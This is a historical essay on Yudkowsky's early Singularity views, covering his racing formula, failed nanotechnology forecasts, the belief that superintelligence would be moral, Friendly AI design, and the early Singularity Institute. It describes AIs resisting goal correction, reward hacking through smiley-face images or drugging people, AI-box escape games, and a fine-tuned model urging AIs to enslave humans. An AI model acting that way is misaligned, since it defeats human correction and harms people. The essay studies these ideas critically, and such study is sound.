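One passage explains how to choose between actions by estimating how likely each action makes each possible future, multiplying that probability by how good the future would be, and adding up the results. In the example, one action gives a 30% chance of nanowar and a 50% chance of the Singularity, while another gives a 20% chance of nanowar and a 45% chance of the Singularity. The remaining probability, 20% for the first action and 35% for the second, is the chance of a future with neither.

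Which action is better can depend on the value of that third future. The first is better, by 50 to 45, if that future is worth nothing, but the second is better, by 62.5 to 60, if it is worth half as much as the Singularity. Yudkowsky did not discuss this, and he expected a world without superintelligence to destroy itself sooner or later.

### The formula of January 2001

On 13 January 2001, Yudkowsky reduced the race to a formula. He was replying to John Marlow, who wanted nanotechnology for its benefits but thought that building an AI brighter than people offered "only certain disaster". Yudkowsky now spoke of Friendly AI, his term for an AI designed to have and keep benevolent goals, and believed he knew how to build one. He wrote that humanity's chance of survival was:

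chance that AI comes first × chance that Friendly AI is possible × chance that the first builders succeed in making theirs Friendly

Suppose humanity's chance of survival is the chance that AI comes before nanotechnology, multiplied by two other chances whose product is 40%. If AI has a 50% chance of coming first, humanity has a 20% chance of surviving. Raising AI's chance to 70% raises humanity's to 28%. Under this formula, anything that speeds up AI improves humanity's prospects, as long as it does not reduce the other two chances.

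The result depends on a premise missing from the formula, that humanity has no chance of surviving if nanotechnology comes first. Yudkowsky stated the premise in the same post: "If nanotech, we're screwed." He said he could see no way of developing nanotechnology that did not end in a short war. But a short war need not kill everyone, and his Plan had included a chapter on what to do if nanotechnology came first. It proposed self-sustaining space stations, so that some people would survive and eventually build an AI. It also proposed designing a crude seed AI in advance that could run on the enormously powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible.

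The complete formula adds these futures:

survival = (chance AI is first × chance of surviving AI) + (chance nanotechnology is first × chance of surviving in that case)

Speeding up AI increases the total only if people are likelier to survive when AI comes first than when nanotechnology does. The following table keeps the chance of surviving AI at 40% when AI comes first:

| Chance of surviving if nanotechnology comes first | Survival if AI has a 50% chance of being first | Survival if AI has a 70% chance of being first |
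|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 28% |
| 24% | 32% | about 35% |
| 60% | 50% | 46% |

If humanity has a 60% chance of surviving nanotechnology, the same effort that seemed to save it reduces its chances from 50% to 46%. Brown had made such an estimate in March 1999, when he thought humanity had "a very good chance" of surviving without an early seed AI. He still wanted faster progress because he did not expect a superintelligence to harm people, and he thought more of them would die of old age if immortality took longer to arrive.

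Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that people who survived nanotechnology would still have to survive AI, and that nanotechnology would make this harder because anyone with a molecular computer could create an AI by brute force without understanding it. But an AI that was already Friendly could help people handle nanotechnology. Bostrom used the same asymmetry in 2002 when he argued for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

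The 60% in the table must therefore cover both dangers. If it covers only nanotechnology, and people then have the same 40% chance with AI, their overall chance is 60% of 40%, or 24%. The middle row shows this case, in which haste still helps, but by three percentage points instead of eight. Haste would do harm here only if people used the extra years to raise their chance with AI above two thirds.

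The race argument could therefore hold despite its most obvious flaw, the missing term, but it then depended on whether people would get better at building safe AI if they had more time. Yudkowsky gave this question little attention because he had not expected safety to take much time.

### What haste would cost

In January 1999 Yudkowsky told Brown that making an AI sane was mostly a matter of "not doing stupid things". If he died halfway through the project, others could probably build a sane seed AI by following the precautions on his website. In October he went further, writing that if benevolent Powers were possible at all, it would be because nothing stood in the way of creating them, not because people had made a heroic effort. On that view, a rushed project would be about as safe as a careful one.

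He put the chance of surviving a Singularity at between 10% and 60%. But he thought survival depended on facts about minds that nobody could change, so working more slowly would not help. He also thought nobody could slow down, because profit and idealism were driving both AI and nanotechnology, and each would become easier to develop until one person could do it alone.

By 2001 he treated survival as depending partly on whether the first builders succeeded. A rushed team is more likely to make mistakes, so the factors in his formula are not independent. Suppose again that nobody survives if nanotechnology comes first, and that haste raises the chance of AI coming first from 50% to 70%. If haste also lowers the chance of surviving AI from 40% to 25%, total survival falls from 20% to 17.5%. Here, haste helps only if the chance of surviving AI stays above about 29%.

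The margin is much smaller if people have a 24% chance of survival when nanotechnology comes first. The whole benefit would then disappear if the chance of surviving AI fell from 40% to 35%. Nobody could estimate any of these numbers to within five percentage points, so the formula could not show that people should hurry. Yudkowsky's own rule in the Plan was that this method is the wrong way to make a decision if small changes in one's picture of the world alter the advice.

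The conclusion became harder to defend as he came to doubt that a superintelligence would be moral without special effort. If Friendliness was difficult, the builders needed the time they would lose by racing.

### The nanotechnology that did not come

Nobody has built Drexler's assembler, and neither gray goo nor nanowar has occurred. The years in Yudkowsky's forecasts have all passed, including 2003 for the earliest nanowar, 2010 for the midpoint and 2020 for the end of his 95% range. The AI half of the Plan also failed, since the Singularity Institute did not produce a seed AI by 2005 or 2010. AI built by others has nevertheless advanced much further than molecular manufacturing, so the technologies are arriving in the order he wanted.

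Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, cited this forecast as a clear failure in Yudkowsky's record. He summarised it as the view that nanotechnology would probably arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and cause extinction by default, and he understood it to be a large part of the case for founding the Institute. The Plan supports him on the Institute's purpose, but it gave a range of dates that extended to 2020. The forecast was wrong by either date. Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time and has since disowned his early work, which matters when judging his later forecasts.

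Part of the reason may be that Drexler's machines are harder to build than he thought, or impossible. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, that there would be no room for them, and that they would stick to the atoms they were moving. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and the ribosomes that make proteins in living cells already assemble molecules precisely without them. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley objected that enzymes generally work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals.

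Smalley was right that living cells do not show that a machine could build almost anything. But his argument about fingers did not rule out the methods Drexler had in mind, which would bring reactive molecules together at chosen places. A speaker in *NanoDebate* (2005) raised the separate problem that, at the scale of molecules, inertia hardly matters and surrounding molecules constantly knock everything about. Biological machines may look like tiny versions of ordinary machinery, but they work on a different principle, so he questioned why Drexler's designs differed so much from them. His objection is a reason to expect serious engineering problems, but it does not prove that they are unsolvable.

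In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing might become. Chemists have since made molecular motors and folded DNA into chosen shapes, and biologists can design new proteins with the help of AI. None of these advances has produced a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that can copy itself outside a laboratory.

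Drexler also changed his mind about gray goo, though not about molecular manufacturing. In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that factories would not need free-roaming replicators. A desktop machine with small tools fixed in place could build products, including parts for another such machine, and like a printer, it could not escape and consume the biosphere. Someone could still make destructive replicators on purpose, but they would be hard to design and of little use for manufacturing. He told an interviewer that year that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He and Phoenix considered deliberate misuse, including new weapons and an arms race, more pressing, so on this point his later view was close to the one Yudkowsky held in November 1999.

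By 2009 the subject seemed less urgent. In *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, Lewis (2009) compared self-replicating nanotechnology with genetic engineering in 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. The biologists already had their technique, while self-replicating nanotechnology was still a proposal that most scientists doubted. Lewis thought it was decades away and recommended looking into a similar conference when it became imminent.

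## Why did the belief that superintelligence would be moral break down?

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky was willing to speed up AI development partly because he expected any superintelligence to be moral, whoever built it. The belief starts from the fact that people need intelligence to work out what is right. If there are truths about morality, as there are about physics, a far more intelligent mind should discover more of them than people have. And if a mind that knows what is right also does it, a superintelligence will act well. That would not guarantee human survival, because the right thing might be to use people's atoms for something better.

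Yudkowsky abandoned this belief between 1998 and about 2003. He first stopped assuming that humans would survive. For several years he still expected a superintelligence to be moral, but thought it might kill everyone and be right to do so.

### The interim meaning of life

On 18 November 1996, ten days before his letter about the end of human history, Yudkowsky announced a web essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. He wanted to convince readers that they could not comprehend beings smarter than themselves, and that discussing life after the Singularity was futile. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

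The meaning was interim because he thought nobody yet knew what life was for. A much smarter mind might find out, so the best thing people could do in the meantime was create one. But he was also sure that such minds would be ethical, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody could comprehend them.

Two weeks later a subscriber signing as Twirlip asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure he was right. Yudkowsky replied with the essay's definition of smartness, which covers what a mind finds obvious, what it can see as obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. These are all kinds of understanding, and a mind could have plenty of each and still want something terrible.

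### Spare atoms

Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians list on 7 September, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, that he had got large parts of the 1996 essay wrong. He had been sure that the Powers would be ethical, and had concluded that he would survive and become a Power himself. He was still sure they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He had once thought they would kill people only if people threatened them, but now thought that simple efficiency might require it.

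He had come to distrust his earlier view for the good reason that it gave him everything he wanted, but he did not slow down. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change if the probabilities varied between 0% and 90%. He added that every earlier generation had died, that humanity would certainly die within a billion years, and that it might not be so horrible to die "giving birth to something greater".

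He thought this attitude let him weigh the arguments calmly, since no answer could upset his plans. But if that was so, he also had little practical reason to find out which answer was true.

Den Otter replied the same day to Yudkowsky's remark that people might not die at all: "But we can't rely on that, can we?" He wanted transhumanists to get rich, set up a research facility and create superintelligence by gradually uploading and augmenting humans rather than starting from AIs.

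Yudkowsky objected the next day that enhancing human brains would take at least a decade, and that he trusted humans even less than AIs. He said the first enhanced humans would build AIs anyway, because designing a new mind is easier than untangling one that evolved. He also thought that the outcome of a Singularity depended far more on external factors than on how it began. He argued that an AI's makers could make it keep the goals they gave it only by shielding it from the truth with some form of insanity, and that an insane AI might leave the world "scoured bare".

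### An argument from a blank slate

In February 1999 Yudkowsky told Bostrom that posthumans would find their own goals whatever goals they started with, and that he could show this formally. His argument begins with an AI that has no goals. If no goal has any value, every action is equally good, so that possibility gives the AI no reason to choose one action over another. The AI can therefore act as if something is valuable, and look for it.

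Suppose there is a 1% chance that anything matters, and that if something does, one action is worth 10 and another is worth 4. Their expected values are then 0.1 and 0.04, since the other 99% adds nothing to either. The first action is still better, so the AI should choose as it would if it were certain that something mattered.

The arithmetic is right, but an AI with no goals would have no reason to do it. Its designers have to build in the rule that it should prefer actions with a higher expected value, and decide what counts as evidence of value. The AI therefore does not start entirely without goals, and the designers' choices could affect what it ends up valuing.

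The argument has a worse problem when people use it to decide whether to build a superintelligence. It equates a universe without objective values with one in which nothing matters to anyone. But people would still want to live, and would want their children to live, even if no law of the universe told them to. The possibility that there is no objective morality therefore still counts in their decision, because that is the case in which they have the most to lose from a machine that was supposed to discover one.

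Bostrom suggested a compromise, which Yudkowsky quoted in the same post. Designers could give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value and leave them free to think about morality. Bostrom reasoned that they would find any objective morality and change their values to match it, and that if none existed, people would be glad the designers had built in respect for human rights.

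Yudkowsky said he would be happy with that as the outcome of a rational debate, but he worried that it would drive the AI insane. He distinguished Arbitrary goals, which programmers impose at startup, from Interim goals, which an AI reaches by reasoning from what it knows. The two kinds of goal might conflict. Programmers have to protect Arbitrary goals with special code that the AI can't touch. They protect Interim goals by explaining in more detail an action's benefits and how it could fail. He wanted the AI's caution to come from understanding that a mistake in its goals could be an unbounded catastrophe.

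The next day Yudkowsky went further, writing that an AI needs no initial goals and that "the idea of an absolutely constant goal system is a chimera". He argued that choices follow from knowledge, so they change as knowledge grows. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour is purposeful action, so anything that behaves intelligently must have goals, though it need not have emotions. A shrewd military commander could do his job without feeling anything, but he would have to know what outcome he was trying to bring about.

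### Can a mind reason its way out of its values?

Yudkowsky thought his own life showed that fundamental values change. His own had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to "do what is right".

Bostrom accepted that people change, but he thought they don't change their deepest values for reasons. Adolescents, for example, acquire new values at puberty without choosing them. When people have reasons for changing a value, the reasons come from something they care about more, so the value they gave up was not fundamental. He also thought that "do what is right" was almost empty, since it sounded like "do what is the best thing to do". Yudkowsky answered that the principle had consequences for him, because he would give up the Singularity if he came to think it was wrong.

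Bostrom illustrated his point with RatioBot, a simple robot that lives on a computer screen. It has a list that gives every possible state of its world a numerical value. As RatioBot learns about its world, it gets better at reaching states with high values, but nothing it learns about the screen shows that the values are wrong. Yudkowsky objected that the human mind does not work that way, and Bostrom agreed. Bostrom's example still shows that a mind could work that way, which was enough to refute the claim that every mind must outgrow its first goals.

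Bostrom did not claim to know what real AIs would do. Yudkowsky insisted that their goals would change no matter what anyone did to prevent it, but Bostrom considered this an open question. He thought that people who were careful enough could probably avoid making AIs that would exterminate them.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom also disagreed about whether people should mind being wiped out by a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had said that he did not intend to let selfish, badly programmed AIs less intelligent than humans wipe out humanity. Bostrom asked whether he felt the same about AIs more intelligent than humans, and said that he himself did not want to be wiped out by those either. Yudkowsky was content to let the more intelligent AIs judge for themselves. He would oppose any attempt to kill everyone, but he reasoned that a mind intelligent enough to be sure it was not making a horrible mistake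 would also be able to succeed in spite of him.

This is a very weak safeguard. A mind could easily be strong enough to overpower Yudkowsky and still be wrong, or not care whether it was wrong.

### Why the starting point matters

If all sufficiently intelligent minds end up with the same goals, it hardly matters how people build the first one, provided it does no damage while immature. In that case, programmers should work quickly. But if a mature Power's goals depend on how it began, its programmers are choosing the future for everyone, perhaps permanently, and should take as long as they need.

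On 25 March 1999 Yudkowsky told Lee Daniel Crocker, another subscriber, that people had to compare the possibility that "late-term Powers are sensitive to the initial conditions" with the possibility that some half-developed superhuman would run amok. He was more worried about the second.

But even a small doubt about whether goals converge is enough to make design important. Suppose someone is 90% sure that they do, and that in this case people have a 50% chance of good treatment however the machine was built, the same odds as the coin flip Yudkowsky spoke of that day. In the remaining 10% of cases, careful design gives people a 60% chance and careless design only 5%. Overall, people then have a 51% chance with careful design and a 45.5% chance with careless design. In a world of six billion people, that difference equals 330 million lives on average, more than died from all causes in six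 years. These numbers are invented, but they show that Yudkowsky needed near certainty about convergence to justify neglecting design, unless delay was itself very dangerous, which he thought it was because of nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky's other remarks that day fit the theory badly. He said he would trust Elisson, the AI he was designing, over any human, including himself, because he knew how its motivational system worked. But if a mature Power's goals do not depend on its design, knowing that design is little help in predicting how the Power will behave.

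Den Otter's position had a similar flaw. He wanted to delay the Singularity until he could transcend himself, because he considered any other Power completely unpredictable and therefore an unacceptable threat. If an objective morality required him to die, he wrote, it could "kiss my ass". But he also believed that transcending might change a person's ethics beyond recognition, so that even the kindest human could become a genocidal Power. If so, his own successor might not care about anything he cared about, and he would gain little by transcending first.

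Yudkowsky raised this problem and also argued that if human Powers would be hostile to one another, only one person could win, and everybody would try to sabotage everybody else. In response, den Otter proposed that a small group pool its money and transcend at the same moment. He had no idea what would happen after that, but said it "wouldn't be a human problem anymore".

Two days later Billy Brown argued that a Power would soon move on to more exotic technology and would not care about its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied that if a Power was even slightly better off with people's atoms than without them, everyone could be dead, unless people had been wise enough to make sure it was ethical. Yudkowsky had already accepted the danger in 1998, but it was Bostrom who concluded that people had to do something about it.

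### From discovering goals to specifying them

By the spring of 2000 Yudkowsky was relying less on objective morality. In January, after den Otter had granted a 50% chance that the future would be a really nice place to live, Yudkowsky was still asking in what sense AI was "*not* something to be excited about". In March the two argued about a Sysop, a superintelligence that would run the solar system much as an operating system runs a computer and stop its inhabitants from harming one another.

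Den Otter maintained that goals always depend on who has them, and that objective morality was wild speculation. He quoted Yudkowsky's view that if goals converge at all, they should behave like facts, which do not depend on anyone's initial opinions. Yudkowsky replied that even if den Otter was right, people might still build a Sysop whose goals were not biased towards itself, and wrote that "if we can create a Sysop with specifiable stable goals, we win". A year earlier, he had called an absolutely constant goal system a chimera.

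He admitted that he had pulled his 30% chance of success "out of thin air", but defended a range of 10% to 70%. He compared AI and den Otter's plan, uploading, as gambles. AI offered each person a 10% to 70% chance of 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with, while uploading offered a 0.0000001% to 0.1% chance of 10⁵⁶ particles.

If more matter is always proportionally better, these figures favour uploading over AI. At best, AI would give a person 7 × 10⁴⁶ particles on average, while uploading would give 10⁴⁷ even at its worst. Yudkowsky's argument works only for someone who would have nearly everything he wanted with the smaller prize. Den Otter was apparently such a person, since he said he would rather have a guaranteed six-billionth of the solar system than a one-in-six-billion chance of getting it all.

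Den Otter also suggested building three to ten Sysops that would vote on every action, like the computers in an airliner. Voting would help against random faults, but not if the designers had misunderstood what they wanted, because they would put the same mistake into every machine.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described the beliefs of people who wanted to bring about a Singularity. In his April 2001 revision, Yudkowsky recalled having been sure that superintelligent meant "super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether the ethics would resemble kindness or love. If superintelligences broke people up for atoms, he wrote, they might be right to do so, and people who understood the issues as well as they did would agree. He thought even a "Shiva-Singularity" certain to kill everyone might be a goal that all humanity could share, because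 dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

He called intelligence "the essence of morality". He argued that nearly everyone in the past, including his younger self, would have got the questions he was discussing wrong because they lacked arguments that people had found since, and that he was probably missing equally important arguments himself. This is a good reason to distrust one's own moral opinions, but it does not show that a machine able to find those arguments would care about them.

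But in the *Principles*, Yudkowsky also wrote that if there was no objective morality, he would choose what he called Apotheosis, or endless growth in mind and life for every human being. He no longer ignored the possibility of a universe without objective values when deciding what to do.

### How Friendly AI was supposed to work

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design that defined Friendly AI as AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The design had to keep working after the AI had improved itself far beyond human level, so it could not depend on the AI being stupid, holding false beliefs, or submitting to force.

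He kept much of the old view. He still thought the AI might discover moral truths that its makers had missed, and he wanted it to act on them. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what was right. If someone later wrote a book called *Creating Friendlier AI* with a better philosophy, the AI should be able to redesign itself to match. The main change was that he now thought all of this depended on how people built the AI.

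The AI would have one ultimate goal, Friendliness, and would pursue anything else, such as more computers, better code or its own survival, only as long as it predicted that this would help it to be Friendly. In an example Yudkowsky discussed, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into a computer to do so, killing everyone. Nothing is wrong with this plan if the proof is the AI's ultimate goal, but killing people defeats the purpose if the AI seeks the proof only because it would be useful to them.

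The programmers would also have to tell the AI what Friendliness is, and they might make mistakes. Yudkowsky therefore wanted it to treat their statements as evidence about its goal, much as a scientist treats measurements as evidence about the world. Suppose a programmer types a rule and says the next day that it was wrong. An AI whose goal is to follow that rule would have a reason to prevent any correction, but one that took the rule as evidence of what the programmers meant would have a reason to change, because the correction is better evidence.

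This still assumes that the programmers know what they mean. To deal with deeper mistakes, the AI would learn why the programmers had chosen their rules. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want to prevent accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. An AI that had learned only the Dexters' rule would keep it forever, but one that had learned the reason for the rule could compare accident rates and switch sides if the Dexters were wrong.

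The AI would examine itself in the same way. It would treat its code as the work of people who could have failed at what they were trying to do, so it would recognize a typing error in its goals as a mistake and have no reason to defend it. Until it was wise enough, extra rules would stop it from doing things like killing people, even if its own reasoning seemed to recommend them, because the reasoning was more likely to be faulty than the rule.

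Bostrom had proposed something similar in February 1999, when he told Brown that designers could give a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values the way its creators had intended. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has since become the best-known advocate of machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. But in all these designs, the AI accepts correction only while it thinks the programmers know something it doesn't. Once it believes it has learned everything they could teach it, it will ignore their objections, and if it learned the wrong lesson, nobody can correct it.

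Yudkowsky also assumed too readily that an AI that understood human judgments would care about them. He argued that the Riemann example alarms people because they can tell that the AI is behaving badly, and that if programmers could build an AI that fully understood such complicated judgments, they might not need to compromise on its design. But an AI could understand that people would object to losing the solar system and take it anyway. The design depended on the AI wanting to be Friendly from the start, and nobody knew how to write a program that reliably wanted anything so complicated.

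### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published a simpler plan in a 2001 article and a 2002 book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into much more intelligent machines as basic values. These would learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever brought a reward, and their reward would be human happiness. Hibbard described this as love for all humans.

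In a chapter on AI risk circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence that learned about happiness from pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". These would earn it far more reward than real people could, and it wouldn't need people to make them.

Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human. No human would mistake a molecular picture for a happy person, he argued, so Yudkowsky was assuming an absurdly bad version of the proposal. Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that engineers can test a recogniser only on things that exist. Two rules can give the same results for every face anyone has photographed but different results for objects nobody has yet made, and a superintelligence could make whichever objects scored highest.

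Later research supports Yudkowsky on this point. Since 2013, researchers have shown that image recognisers that do very well on ordinary photographs can completely misidentify pictures altered slightly to fool them. Hibbard could still say that better recognisers will not have this weakness. But even a perfect one would not fix his plan, because a machine could make real people really happy by drugging them or altering their brains. Counting only lasting happiness would not prevent this, because the machine could use a drug that never wore off.

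Hibbard later changed his design. In a 2012 paper, *Model-Based Utility Functions*, he proposed that a machine should first work out what the world is like and then assign value to that, rather than directly to its sensor readings. This removes the machine's incentive to deceive its own sensors but leaves open what it should value.

Hibbard also thought that AI was a political problem and wanted governments to regulate it. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment with minus signs. Hibbard has continued to campaign, and his page of notes, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists a 2023 article, rejected by both *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, that calls for transparency about AI on the internet.

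### Paperclips

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gave the best-known example of a superintelligence that is not moral. Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It does not hate people, but they are made of atoms it can use, and they might try to stop it. It would also resist being given a better goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips.

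The paperclip example separates knowing what is right from wanting to do it. In the same paper, Bostrom accepted that if thinking can answer ethical questions, a superintelligence could answer them better than people can. The paperclip maker might therefore understand ethics better than any human philosopher ever has, but it would use that knowledge to predict what people would do while it continued making paperclips.

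Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any ultimate goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. He allowed some exceptions. A very stupid system could not have a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

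One argument for the thesis is that planning works the same way whatever the goal. To work out which of its actions would cure the most diseases, a machine has to predict the effects of each action and compare them. It could use the same predictions to work out which action would make the most paperclips. So if a superintelligence with good goals is possible, one with terrible goals should be possible too.

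This is easiest to accept if goals are a separate part of the machine, as they are in RatioBot, but they are less separate in today's language models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes recommended that AIs enslave humans. This supports Bostrom, because a small amount of training made the model's apparent values much worse despite its intelligence. But training only on code changed the model's general behavior, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's 1999 claim that goals are tangled up with the rest of a mind. The experiment doesn't show what a superintelligence would do.

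### The moral realist's answer

Moral realists, who think there are moral facts, can accept that the paperclip maker is good at planning and still deny that it is fully rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he does not care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight headache on a Wednesday. He may plan well and know exactly how much the agony will hurt, but most people would say that something is wrong with his reasoning. A realist can say the same of a machine that understands why torture is wrong but tortures someone anyway to get one more paperclip.

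If full rationality includes responding to moral reasons, a fully rational superintelligence would be moral. But people could still build one that was not fully rational, and it would be just as dangerous, because planning ability is all it needs to take over the world. To rule this out, the moral realist has to claim that a mind can't become extremely good at planning without coming to care about moral reasons. There is little evidence that minds work this way, and some intelligent people knowingly do wrong.

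The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the same disagreement in a 2010 paper on the Singularity. Hume held that reason only tells people how to get what they want, so greater intelligence need not make anyone more moral. Kant held that a fully rational being would be moral. According to *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Chalmers suggested that an AI developed from an emulated human brain would at least begin with something like human values. This precaution would be useful if Hume was right and probably harmless if Kant was.

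Even if moral realists are right, people may not be safe. Moral facts might require a superintelligence to replace humans with happier or wiser beings, as Yudkowsky feared in 1998 and was prepared to accept. Someone who wants humanity to survive needs to show that the moral truth favours survival and that a superintelligence will find and obey it.

### What Yudkowsky remembered

In a series of blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky described how he had come to believe that a superintelligence would be moral. *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008) traces the belief to his parents, who told him, for example when he questioned Judaism, that experience and maturity mattered more than intelligence. He concluded that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. Later someone argued that being good was a matter of wisdom and asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral.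 This sounded to him like the same evasion, and he thought that anyone who doubted the connection between intelligence and morality should try explaining ethics to a chimpanzee. He decided that superintelligence must imply "supermorality".

The archive confirms that he held the belief. In September 1998, less than two years after the essay, he wrote that he had been sure the Powers would be ethical, and still was. He had given up only the assumption that this would save humans. The two accounts also agree that he came across the idea of greater-than-human intelligence in 1996 and knew at once that he would spend his life on it. The 1998 post adds that he found the idea in a library copy of a book by Vinge. But the memoir is the only source for the story about his parents and the conversation about wisdom. He wrote it after he had come to see the belief as a mistake, when a psychological explanation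 would have seemed more necessary than it had while he held the belief.

In other posts from 2008, he recalled that he began working on giving an AI a morality in 2000, as a precaution in case no objective morality existed. The argument with den Otter in March 2000 and the alternative in the *Principles* are both consistent with this account.

The last step is harder to check because its date, late 2002, comes from Yudkowsky's own recollection. He says he realised then how difficult and dangerous his project was, and that nature could kill people who had done everything they were supposed to do. *Creating Friendly AI* shows that he had not reached this point in June 2001. By May 2004, when he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky (2004) thought it more accurate to call a superintelligence a "Really Powerful Optimization Process" than an intelligence. The change therefore came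 between June 2001 and May 2004.

*My Childhood Death Spiral* makes the belief sound like a clever boy's excessive respect for intelligence. It does not mention that Yudkowsky, shortly before he turned nineteen, told the Extropians he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, those he loved and the entire human race.

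## How did these views shape the aims of early AI safety organisations?

The Singularity Institute set out to build a superintelligence and became one of the first organisations that tried to make AI safe. Yudkowsky had proposed it in *The Plan to Singularity*. He founded it in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he knew from the Extropians list, and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. The Atkinses provided its first funding. Soon afterwards, Bostrom defined the kind of disaster that such organisations should prevent. By his definition, the permanent survival of biological humans was neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid such a disaster.

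### From building AI to making it safe

When the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI more intelligent than people. He added that the institute was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects.

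American charities state their main purpose on their tax forms. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the institute's successive versions:

| Years | Mission |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to support a research community |
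| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and to improve humanity's chance of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" |

The institute first aimed to create an AI, then to develop a theory of safe AI, and finally to make sure that AI turned out well, whoever built it. Its 2013 mission still allowed it to build a superintelligence itself "as necessary". The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes a later version that mentions only "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems".

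The institute's projects changed slowly too. In 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language meant for writing AI, and cancelled it in 2003. In 2008 it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. Ben Goertzel led OpenCog and was the institute's director of research. The encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the focus on risk to 2005, but the institute was still helping to build AI three years later. Goertzel stepped down in 2010. In 2013 the institute took its present name, cut back its public outreach and concentrated on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

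The Singularity Institute's leaders saw no conflict between building AI and making it safe. The institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argued that the benefits of AI, and the advantage it gives over competitors, would make a restrictive global treaty very hard to enforce. The institute therefore promoted AI whose good motives would stay stable as it improved itself. Max More had used the same reasoning against Bill Joy. This reasoning leaves out that when a responsible group joins a race, the others have a reason to speed up.

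### SL4 and the Friendly AI guidelines

Yudkowsky started the SL4 mailing list in February 2000 to discuss superintelligent AI, transhumanism and, later, existential risks. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had invented to rank people by how strange a future they could contemplate calmly. Subscribers could take superintelligence for granted and argue about how to build it, which saved time but kept away the people most likely to question the premise.

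SL4 subscribers also tested whether people could keep a superintelligence confined, as Drexler had argued against Vinge. In the AI-box experiments, Yudkowsky played an AI that could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper determined not to release it. He talked his way out twice in 2002 and again in 2005, when the gatekeeper was Carl Shulman. He did not publish the conversations, and he later said he had lost the next two games. The experiments show that a clever person can sometimes persuade a volunteer to release the AI. They are weak evidence about trained guards and no evidence about barriers that don't depend on a guard's judgment.

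In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the list that the Singularity Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to recruit the programmers, who would build an AI, by writing a book about rationality. In May 2004 the institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004) reported that the new director, Tyler Emerson, would build a larger community with the resources to develop Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's writing on rationality eventually appeared as blog posts, which he used in 2009 to start the forum LessWrong. The forum later became one of the main places where people argued about AI safety.

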